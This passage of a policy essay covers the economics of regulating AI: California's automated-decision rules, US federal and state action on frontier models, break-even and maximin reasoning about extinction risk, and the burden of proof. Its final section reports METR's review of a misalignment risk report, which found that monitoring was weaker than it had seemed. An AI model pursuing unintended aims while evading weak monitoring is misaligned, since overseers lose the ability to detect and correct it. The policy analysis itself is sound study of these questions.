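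In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it did so largely to simplify matters for businesses. Software that works with human involvement no longer counts as automated decision-making, and companies no longer have to document how their safeguards address the harms they have identified. The agency calculated that limiting the scope cut the ten-year cost by half, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) records. The other final figures come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*:

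| Version | Cost over ten years | Priced benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | $9.7 billion | almost $190 billion |
| Final rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Less strict alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

Oddly, the estimated benefit rose by about half even though the agency weakened the rules. All of the benefit comes from reduced cybercrime. It grows from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, so the last year accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total. The ten-year window also starts a year later, which raises the total when annual benefits grow this fast, but this can hardly explain the whole increase, since the new estimate starts lower than the old one.

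In the agency's figures, the final rules cost less than the less strict alternative and bring more benefits than the stricter one. A stricter rule that covers more firms should not prevent less crime, so the agency probably carried these figures over from the earlier draft.

The package still passes a break-even test, because less than 2 percent of the estimated benefit would cover its cost. But that benefit comes largely from the audits and risk assessments, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The rules on automated decisions are meant to reduce discrimination and give people more control, but the agency could not find reliable data to put a dollar value on either. The AI part of the package therefore has a cost estimate but no monetary estimate of its benefits, like the EU's high-risk rules in 2021.

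This probably made the rules easier to cut. Narrowing them saved businesses an estimated $4.9 billion, but the calculation left out any protection consumers lost because the agency had never put a dollar value on it.

California also makes companies do some of the weighing of risks and benefits themselves. Under the state's privacy statute, the goal of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit the use of personal data if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. The company has to produce the assessment, so it carries much of the burden of proof, but it is also the first to judge the result.

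### Federal action on frontier models

In 2026 the federal government took a different approach to the most capable models from that of either M-21-06 or the Californian exercise. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the order and the export controls together a licensing system in practice, and licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer.

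Neither step seems to have legally required a cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, binds agencies but not the president, and it covers rules of general application. A voluntary framework is not such a rule, and neither is an order to a single company. A general Commerce Department rule on exports of civilian AI models could have required an analysis, because the executive order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs but not those on non-defence exports.

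No analysis of either step appears to have been published. Outsiders also have little way to find out whether officials did one privately for the framework, since The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

If the Commerce Department acted because it feared a harm it could not yet measure, the withdrawal was a short-lived precautionary measure in the European Commission's sense. An emergency can justify acting before anyone has done the cost-benefit analysis that the Commission also asks for, but it doesn't explain why nobody could publish even a rough break-even figure in the months that followed.

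### The burden of proof in state laws and the Anthropic bill

State laws require less of developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. To impose a penalty, a state must show that the developer broke the law.

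A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would put a heavier burden on the government. According to The Next Web in October 2026, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would protect developers from abrupt withdrawals like the one Anthropic experienced in June. It would also leave little room for even the weak precautionary principle, because it is very hard to prove that a danger is imminent when scientists cannot yet measure it.

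### Is Europe more precautionary?

In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested the usual contrast between Europe and America using case studies and a statistical comparison. For the comparison, researchers drew 100 at random from a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, and scored which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Random sampling avoided relying on the best-known disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food, which are well known partly because the two sides differ so much.

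The researchers found no significant difference in precaution between Europe and the United States on average across the sample. Europe became slightly more precautionary relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine-particle air pollution and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood.

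AI is only one more case, but it fits this mixed pattern better than the stereotype. EU law is stricter, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show compliance before sale and no general federal law in the United States does. But the US government forced two leading models off the market in June 2026, and less than a month later the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

The scores in *The Reality of Precaution* measure how strict each side was, not how officials reached their decisions. AI partly reverses the stereotype about how they decide. The European Commission published a comparison of five options, with costs for most of them, before it proposed the AI Act, but no such comparison has appeared for the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The contrast is slightly unfair, because the AI Act was a general law and the withdrawal was an order to a single company, but orders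 of that kind are the ones that American procedure leaves without a cost estimate.

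## Deciding when the harm could be catastrophic and its probability is unknown

Officials who regulate the most capable models without a cost estimate can offer the excuse that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage, up to human extinction. There is no record of AI causing such events from which to calculate a probability. Cost-benefit analysis can still show what someone would have to believe for a given measure to be worth its cost.

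### What a 1 percent risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the usual value of a statistical life to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, that comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year, without accounting for how well the spending works. During Covid-19, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

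In the model, one person who stands for everybody divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction either happens at the end of a fixed period or does not, and spending on safety makes it less likely. The best split satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, $\eta$ the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent, $\delta$ the risk, and $v$ the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $v$ is about 180. With a 1 percent risk and an $\eta$ of only 0.01, the formula gives about 1.8 percent of GDP.

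In the full version, $\eta$ changes with spending. As a baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk after ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the optimal share averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations, and counting one as large as the present generation raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

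These figures look too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the whole gain with only one year's spending. When all ten years are counted, the quick formula gives about 0.2 percent of GDP and the full baseline gives zero.

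The model still supports large spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. With ten years of costs counted, optimal spending in the model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. More recently, the experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. But these estimates are opinions, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

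The model's other weak point is that it depends on an assumption about how effective the money would be. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to this under the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, and also worries that spending $100 billion a year might make matters worse. The model excludes that possibility because it treats more spending as always lowering the risk.

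### Break-even analysis applied to extinction

Break-even analysis avoids some of these guesses by calculating how effective a programme must be to justify its cost. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. A safety programme that costs $10 billion a year therefore breaks even if each year's spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 3 in a million, which is equivalent to preventing 1,000 deaths a year on average.

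The $3.3 quadrillion is more than a hundred times the country's annual GDP, and nobody could pay it, but the calculation uses it only to price a very small change in each person's risk, much smaller than the 1-in-10,000 risks in the wage studies. A lower total raises the threshold but doesn't change the conclusion much. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of extinction, $600 trillion, puts the threshold at about 17 in a million.

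The programme passes only if it lowers the risk by at least 3 in a million. Under the baseline assumptions in Jones, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1.2 in a million, so the programme would fail. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the same money would lower it by about 6 in a million, and the programme would pass. These estimates are probably too pessimistic about research, because the model treats the first $10 billion as hardly more productive per dollar than the first trillion, and the first projects in a neglected field should achieve more than that.

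A programme might also pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. In an October 2025 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger asked when measures against AI risks would justify their costs. They described plausible AI accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that such accidents could become frequent enough to offset much of AI's benefit, even if each falls far short of a national disaster. Preventing ten accidents a year that would each cost $1 billion would cover the $10 billion, and regulators could soon check such a claim against experience.

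Officials need another method for the worst cases. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would give officials a better estimate of the damage, though not necessarily of its probability.

### Tiny probabilities and the price of delay

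It is also suspicious that the risk of extinction so easily justifies a cost of $10 billion, because a large enough possible loss can justify almost any expense, even if somebody made up its probability. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) discusses this problem as "fanaticism". For example, some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of collapsing the Earth into a very dense ball. If suggesting that a technology could cause extinction is enough to justify banning it, regulators should perhaps have banned accelerators.

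It is hard to find a principled point at which to stop accepting lower probabilities in exchange for larger payoffs. Saving a million people with near certainty is better than saving one for sure, and saving ten million with a slightly lower probability seems better still. If this step is repeated often enough, the best option is one that almost certainly achieves nothing. Phillips-Robins suggests that regulators should trust an estimate less as its claimed payoff grows, since a claim that a policy will save billions of lives more often reflects a bad evaluation than a good policy. They should also be able to defend the policy in words, without the calculation.

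For AI, the fanaticism objection applies more to programmes for reducing the risk than to the risk itself. A 5 percent risk is not tiny, but a programme might lower it by only 3 in a million. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the risk, and no test could detect it, so the programme's defenders have to explain how the research would lead to safer models.

Estimates can also go wrong because extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve implies. The economist Martin Weitzman showed for climate change that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss becomes infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Analysts can avoid this result by capping the loss at extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on where they set the cap.

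The opposite objection is that caution forfeits large benefits, which the break-even formula can include. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year costs 1 percent of US GDP, about $280 billion, and postpones treatments that would have saved 50,000 Americans. Both figures are invented. The delay is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least 78,000 expected deaths, which means lowering the probability of extinction by about 240 in a million, nearly 80 times the threshold for the research programme. Earlier work by Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but lower mortality gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

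### Choosing without probabilities

So far every calculation has used at least a rough probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Sunstein thinks this situation is rare in regulation but does occur, and that AI may be an example.

Break-even analysis sometimes works even when the probability of a catastrophic harm is unknown. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings at least $600 million of benefits. The method fails if a technology brings $900 million of benefits and might cause any of a wide range of exceptionally serious harms. Treating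 all the outcomes as equally likely does not help, since nobody has a reason to think they are.

Some philosophers recommend maximin in such cases, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends it as a version of the precautionary principle under three conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
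- The risky option has an outcome they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. In his example, a person who chooses option A either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who chooses option B gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people who didn't know the probabilities would risk being shot for an extra $50.

Sunstein accepts the logic but worries that it covers only easy cases, because protection against real dangers usually costs a great deal. He compares two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, the other with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. The first is better under maximin because its worst outcome is less bad. Whether choosing it is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for, since the difference between −5 and −6 could be trivial or a matter of life and death.

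Following maximin can mean giving up a better average outcome. If the bad outcome is equally likely under both options, the first option is better on average only when that probability exceeds 83 percent. If the second option's bad outcome were −600 instead of −6, the first would be better on average when the probability exceeds 0.8 percent. A regulator following maximin would choose the first option in both cases, but could do so with far more confidence when the bad outcome is −600.

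Sunstein therefore proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis of maximin itself. Regulators compare how much worse the worst case is with how much they would lose by avoiding it. They need some idea of the size of each outcome, but not its probability. They also have to consider other dangers, because a society that spends heavily on every conceivable catastrophe may have nothing left for a serious harm that is 90 percent likely. Even so, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the danger is a real catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among the examples.

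### Does caution about AI cost little?

Gardiner's second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A permanent ban on advanced AI clearly fails the condition.

Smaller measures may pass a cost-benefit test. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research means customers lose some services, but it doesn't delay new capabilities. In the baseline model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cuts capability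 research. These results depend on assumptions about the starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces them.

The United States could also lose its lead over China by being cautious. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it could slow down and keep its lead if export controls hold, because its advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than in being a few months ahead in research. The argument is about national strategy, so it doesn't cover patients who would wait longer for a new treatment.

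How much is lost depends on the precautionary measure as much as on the technology. A month of extra testing before a release could meet Gardiner's condition that little be lost, but a ten-year delay could not.

### Can a regulator avoid guessing?

Phillips-Robins rejects the maximin argument's premise that no probability can be assigned to the harm. People may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, which they would not do if they thought an attack likely. Likewise, a policymaker who does nothing about AI is making a choice, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough or the remedies poor enough. Since the decision always implies some probability, officials should state it and try to improve the estimate.

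He also argues that maximin is of little practical use. It would reject a drug that would save thousands of lives if the drug had a 0.001 percent chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. When a pandemic is possible, no policy can rule out the worst case. And regulators who consider only credible threats, as Gardiner advises, need some idea of probability to decide which threats are credible.

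Sunstein replies that a choice reveals what a person believes but not whether the belief has any basis. One could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. The political theorist Jon Elster noted that a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

Phillips-Robins's approach is more practical for a regulator who has to decide, although Sunstein is right that an implied probability is not evidence. An official who rejects the $10 billion programme is in effect judging that it would lower the risk by less than 3 in a million, and others can ask why. A decision based on maximin contains no comparable judgment for them to question. Maximin is still useful as a check when estimates differ so widely that the calculation could support any decision, which is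 roughly the situation with extinction from AI.

### Precaution as a duty and as a ban

Bryan Druzin and co-authors argued in 2025 that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and they based this duty on the precautionary principle. Such a duty would be economically useful because protection against a global catastrophe benefits even countries that contribute nothing, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others. A legal obligation could counter that temptation even before governments agree on a probability. They would still need some comparison of costs and effects to decide which measures to take and how much to spend.

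The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on developers. They would have to convince most scientists and the public as well as a regulator.

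The paralysis objection applies here, since people may die waiting for medicines that superintelligence would have discovered. Supporters can answer that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent, although ending the delay would not help those who had already died. Their position is most persuasive if the wait is short, but the Statement sets no time limit, and scientists may not reach consensus for decades.

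### One finding and two decisions

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to METR that monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

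If a regulator had to decide on a release using only this review, the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the government had to show that the model is dangerous, the release would go ahead, because the best available judgement is that the risk is low. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which would require proof of an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would have almost no case for blocking it. If the developer had to show that the model is safe, as the maker of a new medicine must, the regulator would block the release, because the evidence does not rule out misalignment.

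Cost-benefit analysis would not settle the matter without a numerical probability. A "low" probability could mean one in a million, which implies an expected loss of $3.3 billion in American lives, or one in a thousand, which implies $3.3 trillion. More testing would help only if the tests could distinguish safe AI models from dangerous ones. $d'$ measures this ability in Kaivanto's model.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also limits how long anyone can rely on the finding. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model needs a new assessment. The burden of proof determines whether the government must produce that assessment before blocking the next release or the developer must produce it before going ahead.
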